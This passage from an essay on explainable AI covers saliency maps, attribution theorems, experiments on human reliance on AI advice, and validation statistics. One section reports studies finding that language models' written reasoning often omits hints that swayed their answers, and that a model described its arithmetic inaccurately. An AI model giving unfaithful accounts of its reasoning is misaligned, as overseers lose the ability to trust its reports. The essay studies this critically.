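The maps also raised false alarms. For a normal model that ignored the tag, they still resembled the ideal map of a faulty model, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61. Guided BackProp scored highest at showing the tag, both when the model used it and when the model ignored it. The 2018 results suggest that this is because a method that mostly traces outlines will highlight a printed tag whether or not the model depends on it.

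Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend using a dog classifier. When the classifier was faulty and nobody had warned them, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only for those using a tool that measures how much a model depends on concepts the user chooses in advance.

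In reply, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models, then trained a separate classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty or a normal model. When the fault was a small square in the corner of simple images, the classifier was right about 80% of the time from heat maps and 89% from lists of influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on some images that did not contain the square.

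This shows that the fault leaves traces in the explanations. But the classifier had learned from dozens of labelled models with that same fault. An engineer who has one model with an unknown fault has no such examples, so the result is more useful to people designing new tools than to people using the current ones.

### The COVID-19 X-ray models

Explanation tools have nevertheless exposed a serious fault in medical models. Early in the pandemic, several teams announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation tools to show that such networks relied on features unrelated to the disease. This was almost inevitable, because the training X-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted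 the diagnosis.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe the investigation, in which saliency maps highlighted the image edges and the laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. The researchers then swapped markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. In new hospitals, where the markers no longer correlated with the diagnosis, the networks lost about half their performance.

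The swap was important because a map can highlight a marker that a model ignores, as the false alarms with the hospital tag show. Here the researchers used the maps to see where to look, then established that the networks used the markers by changing the images. The evidence is less conclusive in a later study, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*. Maps for one network highlighted the lower lungs, where signs of disease might appear, but also tubes, wires and written annotations. The study describes the highlighting of these other features only as possible evidence of shortcuts.

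The case is consistent with the experiments on unknown faults. The markers were visible, they appeared in the images the researchers examined, and anyone familiar with X-rays would know that a letter in the corner is not a symptom. If the signal had been a background blur, or had been missing from those images, the same tools would probably have helped much less. So explanations can reveal a fault nobody suspected, but an explanation that shows nothing wrong is weak evidence that there is no fault.

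### What a feature score cannot settle

Bilodeau and others have proved a more general limit on some of the most popular tools. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores $\phi_j$ for the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline:

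$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

A method is linear if it scores each feature's effect on its own whenever the model just adds those effects up. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used tool that divides the credit for an output among the features.

A model with one feature shows the problem with these properties. Suppose the feature's value is 0 and the baseline is 1. Completeness then forces the score to be $f(0)-f(1)$. Now suppose two models both output 0 when the feature is 0 and when it is 1. In between, the first model's output rises and then falls, while the second's falls and then rises. The feature gets a score of zero in both models, although a small increase in it would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

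Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always build such pairs if the models are flexible enough, as neural networks usually are. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model behaves in one way or another near a given case. Let the specificity be the worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour and the sensitivity the worst-case chance of recognising the second. The theorem is that

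$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A person who ignored the scores and flipped a coin would get 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1.

People do draw the conclusions that this theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took scores close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit. A zero score does not show this, and a positive score does not show that increasing a feature would increase the output.

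The theorem is about the worst case, and networks trained on real data might behave better. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets and checked the scores against what happened when they changed a feature and ran the network again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, both at showing which direction to change a feature and which features the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

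They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient's age affected a score can have someone change the age and see whether the score changes. This means giving up on a single summary that answers every question, and someone still has to think of the right question. In the multiplication example, changing $x_1$ alone would reveal nothing, and one would have to change both numbers to see how they interact.

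Peters, in the exchange with Koskinen, made another common suggestion, to compare several explanation tools. Schuster and Boge agree that consistent results are a good sign but warn that all the tools may be wrong together. They want each tool to give consistent explanations across related cases before anyone treats its agreement with the others as evidence. Agreement also means little when tools share an approach. The surrogate and the gradient agreed about $x_1$ because both approximate the model with a straight line near the same point.

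Retraining causes a different kind of instability. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can include every feature and be both faithful to each model and stable across retrained models. If one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on the ratio of debt to income, a faithful ranking of the two features has to change between models, so it cannot be stable. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable.

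This instability is not necessarily a fault for someone relying on a particular model. If the lender's current model depends mainly on income, a ranking with income at the top is correct even if next month's model will depend mainly on debt. The average would describe the collection of models better than it would describe the one that refused the loan. But the lender should not tell applicants that income is generally the most important factor, since its rank in the current model could be an accident of training.

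### Language models that explain themselves

A large language model can explain its own answer in words, which many people find easier to believe than a heat map. But the explanation may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer, even though both come from the same system.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. The school method shows why the answer is 95, but it is a poor description of how the model reached it. The tracing method is approximate, although the team tested parts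 of its findings by altering the model's internal activity.

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can apparently omit what influenced the answer, just as an account written afterwards can. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

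In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted activity patterns representing particular concepts into Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the inserted concept in about a fifth of trials. This suggests that a model's internal state can sometimes cause it to report that state accurately, though not often enough for anyone to rely on a single report.

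These rates describe models from 2025, but the experiments suggest a more general lesson. If a model's written reasoning mentions a hint, that is some evidence that the hint mattered, but leaving it out is little evidence that the model ignored it. A doctor who reads a sensible argument for a model's diagnosis can check each medical claim, and those claims may support the diagnosis, but she should not assume that nothing else influenced the answer.

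### Explanation or rationalization

People can also make explanations misleading on purpose. Some critics argue that post hoc explanations are rationalizations even when everybody acts in good faith. The philosopher Boris Babic gave an example in a 2022 talk, which appears in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*. A judge denies a prisoner parole, and the court clerk says it was because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. The shirt correlates with the decision, but it wasn't the judge's reason.

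Babic and colleagues had called the result "ersatz understanding" in 2021. Fleisher puts their objection in what he considers its best form:

1. A post hoc explanation uses a model that computes something different from the original model.
2. The explaining model sometimes gives different outputs from the original.
3. If both of these are true, the explanation probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
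4. So post hoc explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. If a simple model always matched the original, people could use it instead and would have nothing left to explain. He rejects the third premise for much the same reason as Holm, who pointed to the ideal gas law, but he adds a more extreme example. Vampire bats share blood with other bats that have failed to feed. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and the bats reproduce asexually. These assumptions are far from true, but they remove complications and make it easier to see how sharing can benefit each bat in the long run.

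Fleisher thinks LIME works similarly. Its linear formula is simple enough for people to understand. It sets the weights of unimportant features to zero, so people know what to disregard. And it focuses on small changes to the input, which are often the ones a loan applicant could make.

The comparison defeats the general objection, since a false model can give people understanding. It gives less reason to trust any particular explanation. Biologists know that bat populations are finite and chose to ignore this, but someone who sees a weight of zero for $x_1$ in the multiplication example does not know what LIME has left out. The zero could mean that the feature is irrelevant or that it matters only in combination with another feature.

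Fleisher answers that people should judge these explanations as they judge scientific models, by how well they fit the evidence and predict new results. He admits that LIME and SHAP sometimes disagree about which features matter most, and that successful uses may currently be rare. His defence therefore gives people a reason to keep developing and testing the tools, but not to believe an untested explanation.

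*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) bases its case for post hoc explanations on how scientists use them. Oh thinks an explanation can contribute to knowledge if researchers treat it as an approximation, state its limits and test what it suggests about the world. The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue. Most accounts of the disease concentrate on beta cells, which make insulin. The best network depended mainly on two other types of cell and on nerve tissue.

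The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the clusters of hormone-producing cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distances and found that the clusters were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass. The measurements justify this finding, whether or not the heat maps were faithful. Oh's example shows that explanations can be useful for suggesting hypotheses, which is less demanding than justifying belief in an output.

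### A faithful explanation of a reliable model

Suppose that researchers solved all these problems and could explain a reliable model with perfect accuracy. One might think that they could then read off how the world works. Oh, writing with Helen Jin two years later, argues that they could not. Oh and Jin reason as follows:

1. To show that a model is reliable, people compare its outputs with what happens in the world.
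2. To show that an explanation is faithful, people compare it with the model.
3. Neither comparison shows whether the model reaches its outputs in the way that the world produces the outcomes.
4. So a reliable model and a faithful explanation do not, by themselves, justify a claim about how the world produces the outcomes.

One program squares a whole number $n$ by multiplying it by itself. Another adds the first $n$ odd numbers, so for 4 it calculates $1+3+5+7=16$. Both are always right. A perfectly faithful explanation of the second program would describe a series of additions. If some natural process produced the same results by multiplication, a scientist who took the explanation as an account of that process would be wrong, and she could not detect the mistake from the program's record of correct answers.

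Oh and Jin also describe a more realistic case based on the COVID-19 research. Sick patients may lie or stand differently for an X-ray, and a network might learn to recognise the position instead of the disease. If position and disease went together in every hospital where researchers tested the network, it would do well everywhere, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal that it was recognising the position. To discover this, researchers would have to alter the images or find a ward that positions every patient the same way. They would need to know something about X-rays and patients to think of either test.

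Researchers could respond by building scientific knowledge into the model, so that it can only work in ways that match the real process. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model might describe the world correctly. But the justification would come from the knowledge the researchers put in. The model might also carry out each permitted step in a way that has no counterpart in nature.

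Their conclusion concerns claims about causes and mechanisms. They agree with Durán that someone can be justified in believing a reliable model's prediction without knowing why it is right. As with Deep Patient, a doctor could believe the network's diagnosis as long as conditions stayed the same. A faithful explanation would still be useful to her. With one, she would know that the network needed testing again if the hospital later changed how it positioned patients.

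## Whether explanations help people decide when to rely on a model

A doctor with a faithful explanation still has to decide whether to act on the output. The explanation would help most if it led her to accept the model's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Researchers usually call this appropriate reliance. They study it by having people do a task with a model's advice and showing explanations to only some of them.

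### Agreement and appropriate reliance

People often agree with a model more when they see explanations. They may have become better at recognising its correct outputs, or they may just have become less critical. Suppose a model is right about 80 cases out of 100, and a person works through all of them under three invented conditions:

| | Correct outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Cases of appropriate reliance |
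|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Explanation A | 68 | 18 | 86 | 70 |
| Explanation B | 68 | 2 | 70 | 86 |

Explanation A raises agreement by 16 cases but does not improve reliance, while Explanation B improves reliance by 16 cases without changing agreement.

Some studies cannot show whether explanations help people decide when to rely on a model or only make them agree with it more often. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* covers only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, so anything that made people agree more also made them more accurate.

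Even a rise in appropriate reliance can come from persuasion alone. If a model is right in a share $p$ of cases, and people accept a share $a$ of its correct outputs and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, appropriate reliance is

$$pa + (1-p)(1-b).$$

An explanation that raises both $a$ and $b$ by $d$ changes this by $(2p-1)d$, which is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time. If the model is right 80% of the time, making people 5 percentage points more likely to accept any output produces a gain of 3 points, even though they are no better at spotting errors. Researchers therefore have to look at correct and wrong outputs separately to find out whether explanations help people decide *when* to rely on a model.

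### Apartment prices and beer reviews

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on estimating apartment prices. In each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The predictions came from a formula that used either two features or eight, and some people also saw the formula. In the New York version, it added $350,000 for each bathroom.

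People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw an opaque eight-feature model, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, people corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the formula also didn't make people correct the price less in an experiment where they wrote down their own estimates before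 they saw the model.

Unfaithful explanations cannot be to blame for these results, because people were looking at the formula itself.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations had seemed to help, the model alone was more accurate than either the people alone or the people and model together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time. In a task like that, people can improve just by agreeing with the model more often.

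Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the model's recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. With the recommendation and the score, people reached 89%. When the researchers added words highlighted by LIME, people reached 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations the researchers prepared by hand did no better.

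On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the model's mistakes on book reviews themselves and so learned to rely on it less.

### Clinicians and a biased model

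Online workers judging beer reviews have little at stake and no special training. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a seriously flawed model. The clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

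The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% with a standard model and explanations, compared with working without AI. It fell by 11.3% with a systematically biased model, and explanations did not make up for the harm even though they revealed the flaw. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations showed the model responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

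The gain of 4.4% includes whatever clinicians learned from the predictions, so it doesn't measure what the explanations added. A study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans measured the two effects separately. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

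*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies, including this one, in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured effects on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. But some of these studies compared a model plus explanations with no model at all, and most of the 51 involved ten clinicians or fewer.

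Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians more or less likely to accept a model's errors. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found mixed effects and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the model 86% of the time even on images that the researchers had chosen because it misclassified them. In both studies that found a benefit, the researchers had designed the explanations to prevent uncritical acceptance, for instance by presenting contrasting ones.

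Clinicians can also ignore a model altogether. In the only real-time trial that Ud Din and colleagues found, 45 emergency physicians received accurate predictions with heat maps during their work and did not change their diagnoses.

### Explanations from language models

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People who saw explanations also tended to be more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

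In an experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on correct predictions more than on wrong ones, and the difference was clearest when they saw the prediction alone. Explanations increased reliance mostly when the predictions were wrong, and did not meaningfully change people's overall accuracy.

In the most recent study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the model gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. However, the increase in acceptance of correct advice did not differ significantly from the increase in acceptance of wrong advice. We would expect both results if the explanations made people more willing to accept the model's advice in general, because the model is usually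 right.

People also have trouble judging the explanations themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time rated unfaithful ones just as trustworthy as genuine ones.

### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' $g$, which divides the gap between two average performances by the typical spread among individuals. On average, people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$). Explanations made no significant difference. The gain over people alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without.

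Most of those experiments used older kinds of model. A later analysis by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or similar content. The team used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.35$).

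This time, gains over people alone were larger when the AI provided an explanation. This is the best statistical evidence so far that explanations help, though Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and warn that studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Persuasive explanations would also produce a gain over people alone wherever the AI is better at the task than the person, and in the decision tasks the AI was usually much better. The finding therefore doesn't conflict with the experiments in which explanations made people accept right and wrong answers alike.

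### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the output. Suppose a model reports that a maze has a solution. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the model also draws a path, she can trace it in seconds. The path need not be faithful to how the model reached its answer, because any path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the maze has a solution. But a path that runs through a wall does not show that the maze has none.

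Highlighting part of a text can let people check a model's answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, they can check the answer against a highlighted sentence in a trusted source. But if a model calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the review as a whole may still be negative.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations let people verify the model's recommendations. In all five where they did, people working with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 results, two of them from Bansal and colleagues. In those three, people working with the model also did better than either alone when they saw only recommendations and confidence scores, without explanations.

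The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld devised the theory to explain already published results, and they judged for themselves which explanations allowed a check. A new experiment would be better evidence, and they suggest one in which people must say which of a maze's three exits is closest. If they are right, a drawing of the shortest path to one exit will not help people beat the model, but drawings of the shortest paths to all three will.

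Some later findings fit the theory. In the 2025 language-model experiment, people relied less on incorrect answers when they were given sources, which a reader can look up. Inconsistencies within an explanation had the same effect, presumably because a reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the answer. The results on persuasive explanations suggest refining the theory: checking has to be not only possible but easy. A person could look up the claims in a written argument, but if that takes much longer than reading it, many people will accept the argument unchecked.

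The trial with the biased model is harder to fit into this account. A map showing that the model responded to bone density does not let a clinician verify whether the patient has pneumonia. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose a fatal flaw, but think this rarely helps, partly because a person who rejects the output must then solve the problem from scratch. In this trial, doing so would have helped, because the clinicians had been more accurate without the biased model. The explanations contained useful information, but the clinicians did not act on it.

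For some outputs, no explanation could show whether the output is correct. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) contrasts a model that classifies a mole as cancerous with one that picks the best candidate for a job. A biopsy can show whether the classification is right, with or without an explanation. No such test exists for the choice of candidate, because members of a hiring committee can reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good.

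### Confidence scores, warnings and divided work

Most explanations may not help people tell right outputs from wrong ones, and it is unclear whether showing the model's confidence, which is simpler, would help. Bansal and colleagues found that people did about as well with confidence scores alone as with scores and explanations. But everyone who saw the model's recommendation also saw its score, so the result does not show that the scores helped. In the 2024 pooled results, showing confidence made no significant difference.

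A confidence score cannot distinguish between outputs that share it. If a model gives 100 outputs a confidence of 90% and the score is accurate, about ten of them are wrong, but the score does not show which. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* mentions a study in which scores helped people match their trust to the model's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, for this reason. A busy person can still use scores to decide which outputs to check first.

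Knowing a model's past accuracy may be enough for some decisions. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, discusses a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. Doctors who saw this explanation might distrust the model, since a priest's visit does not cause death. But Shah thinks doctors deciding whether to call the family need to know only that nine of the last ten such predictions were right. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it works because the decision does not depend on why the patient is dying.

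Warnings about unusual cases have better experimental support. The message about the odd apartment improved people's estimates whether or not they could see the formula. Such a warning directs attention to the particular case, and another program could issue it even if no one understood the model. But someone has to know in advance which cases are unusual.

How much any of this helps also depends on how good people are at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same design for two tasks, with a model that was right 73% of the time on each. In some conditions, people also read how accurate the model was on that type of case. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model. Vaccaro and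 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the model. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

Another approach is to stop asking people to judge every output. In a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, a model classified some images itself and passed the rest to a person, based on its estimate of which of them was more likely to be right. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI had divided the work, though this finding too is exploratory.

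### Engineers looking for faults

Fok and Weld limit their claim to people deciding individual cases. An engineer testing a model is instead looking for faults that affect many cases, and she can run further tests on anything suspicious, as the researchers did with the laterality markers in the COVID-19 X-rays.

The apartment experiments illustrate the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the model's formula that it would put far too much value on extra bathrooms, so they designed the apartment with three bathrooms. Showing participants the same formula made them less likely to correct for this error.

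Technical training alone does not explain the difference. Robbins cites a study in which people with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine learning did an end user's task, classifying cases with or without SHAP explanations. The explanations confused them and did not improve their performance.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that misuse of explanations is no reason to give up on them. Many researchers misuse p-values, a standard statistical measure, and the remedy is to train them better, not to abandon significance testing. They would likewise train clinicians to use explanations better. They also think explanations are easier to use with health records than with images, because a single entry such as a glucose level has a clear meaning, unlike a single pixel. A doctor who sees something odd can then report it to people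 who can investigate.

Before a hospital counts on this, someone would have to show that trained clinicians catch more of a model's errors with explanations than without.

### Poor use and good evidence

These experiments mostly measure whether people reached the right answer, but justification depends on the grounds they had for it. Fok and Weld raise a similar objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. A model might make the same favourable prediction for two identical loan applications, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the lender relied on the model appropriately in the first case and inappropriately in the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would rather call reliance appropriate when a person accepts the model's output because she can expect it to do better than she would. This definition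 is closer to justification, since a justified belief can turn out false.

An explanation that most people misuse can therefore still be good evidence for someone who reads it carefully. A clinician in the trial who noticed that the model was responding to bone density, and knew this was irrelevant, had an undercutting defeater for its diagnosis, regardless of the trial's average result.

A reliabilist judges a method by how often it leads people to true beliefs, and the method here includes the person as well as the model. In the beer-review task, people who used the model with a confidence score were right 89% of the time, and adding highlighted words did not improve their accuracy. On this view, the highlights did not make the average participant's beliefs better justified. A more careful reader is using a different method, which may be more reliable, but the average does not show by how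 much.

The results bear more directly on what hospitals can reasonably assume. A hospital that buys a model with an explanation tool and expects its doctors to catch the model's errors is predicting how ordinary doctors will perform under time pressure, and the trials so far give that prediction little support. Many people also find the Explanation View attractive because they expect explanations to help doctors tell a model's good outputs from its bad ones. The results weaken this reason for holding the view, since explanations did not help people do this in most of the experiments. Holm's version of the view concerns what justifies a doctor in relying on a model, so no experiment on accuracy could refute it.

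## Whether a validation record holds for the next case

If doctors seldom catch a model's errors by reading explanations, a hospital has to rely more on the model's validation record, its results on cases outside the training data. A doctor then needs to know what that record implies about her next patient. She can work this out precisely with statistics if the patient comes from the same population as the test cases. The best-documented failures happened when models were used on cases that differed from the test cases.

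### What a test result guarantees

The simplest validation record is $n$ independent tests with no failures. For such a record, $3/n$ is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the remaining 5%, since $\ln 0.05\approx -3$. At that confidence level, 300 cases without a failure rule out failure rates above 1%. A hospital that wanted to rule out rates above 0.01% would need 30,000.

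The bound holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose a hospital tests an eye-disease model on 1,000 photographs, ten from each of 100 patients, and the model tends to fail on all of a patient's photographs or on none. The hospital has effectively run closer to 100 tests than 1,000, so the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%.

Most models make some errors, and a similar guarantee covers them. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe it as a limit on the chance that a model's test score differs appreciably from its accuracy in the population. One version, Hoeffding's inequality, is

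$$P\bigl(|\text{test score}-\text{accuracy}|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 cases, the chance that the score is off by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. The hospital would need 25,000 cases to get the same assurance for an error of one percentage point or more. The guarantee applies before the cases are drawn. As Grote and colleagues note, an unrepresentative sample can still mislead people, who could not tell from the score that the sample was unrepresentative.

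Developers lose the guarantee if they use the test cases to choose a model. If 100 models each guess yes or no at random on 100 cases, the chance that at least one gets 60 or more right is about 94%. A developer who tried them all and reported the best score would probably seem to have found a model that does better than chance. For this reason, Grote and colleagues say that developers can use a test set only once. Developers can't rely on the training score instead, because a deep network can fit pure noise well and then fail on new cases.

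These guarantees do not depend on what happens inside the model, so they hold for a network whose workings nobody can follow as well as for a formula with two terms. This supports the view that tested reliability is enough. But the guarantees cover only new cases from the same distribution as the test cases.

### When the patients change

Suppose a model is right for 97% of patients in group A and 77% of patients in group B. If a share $b$ of a hospital's patients belong to group B, the model's overall accuracy there is

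$$0.97(1-b)+0.77b=0.97-0.2b.$$

The model is 95% accurate at a hospital where 10% of patients belong to group B and 85% accurate at one where 60% do, although its accuracy for each group is the same at both. This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to train or test a model and the cases it is applied to in use.

The second hospital can predict the drop if it has separate results for the two groups. A doctor who knows that her patient belongs to group B should expect 77% at either hospital. Separate results help less when the relation between patients' features and their outcomes changes, as it would have if hospitals had started sending asthmatic pneumonia patients home. The figures for each group would then be out of date too.

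A change in how common a disease is affects a model's alarms even if the model does as well as ever on both sick and healthy patients. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, measured how Google's system for diabetic eye disease performed in routine use. It recognised 97.0% of severe cases (its sensitivity) and correctly graded 96.4% of the other patients as not severe (its specificity). If these rates stayed the same, 10,000 patients would produce the following results:

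| Share of patients with severe disease | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 970 | 324 | 75% |
| 3.7% | 359 | 347 | 51% |
| 1% | 97 | 356 | 21% |

In the Indian sample, 3.7% of patients had severe disease and 50.7% of the alarms were true, which fits the middle row. If the programme expanded to healthier people, about four in five alarms could be false. Its all-clears would become safer, since it would miss only three severe cases in the bottom row, compared with 30 in the top row. The same record can therefore justify relying on a model's negative outputs while giving much weaker support to its positive ones. A doctor needs to know how common the disease is among her patients to tell which row applies, and she would not learn that from an explanation of one alarm.

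### Google's eye-disease system in use

The same system had a difficult start in Thailand. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes how a Google team visited 11 clinics over eight months to interview nurses and watch them screen patients. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had designed it to reject any image below a quality threshold, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images it rejected had to visit a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also caused delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten people in two hours.

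In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) trace the trouble to a tension between the model's quality threshold and the images that clinics with limited resources can produce. Theunissen and Browning overstate the trouble when they write that the system "rarely worked". The accounts from the clinics describe refusals and delays, not frequent wrong diagnoses. During the study, the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images before anyone sent the patient elsewhere.

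Later results were better. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, used the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites, with a retina specialist checking every image as a safeguard. The system was right about sight-threatening disease 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the specialists. It caught 91.4% of the cases, and they caught 84.8%.

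By the time of the Indian study, the system had screened more than 600,000 people there. Brant and colleagues drew random images about once a quarter and had three eye specialists grade each one. The system still rejected 20.9% of the images as unusable, and the specialists rejected 13.1%. For patients over 60, the system rejected 32.5%.

The system referred all 146 patients with severe disease in the sample, although it graded four of them too low. Brant and colleagues report this as a miss rate of 0% and estimate that the system has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease. But by the rule of three, finding no misses in 146 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2%, which would be roughly 450 people in a group of 22,200. The study also included only images on which all three specialists reached a consensus, and these may have been easier to grade than the rest.

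An explanation of the system's grades would not have warned the Thai clinics that the system would reject many patients' photographs without grading them. A trial run on a few hundred of the clinics' own photographs would have shown how many it rejected.

### Epic's sepsis model

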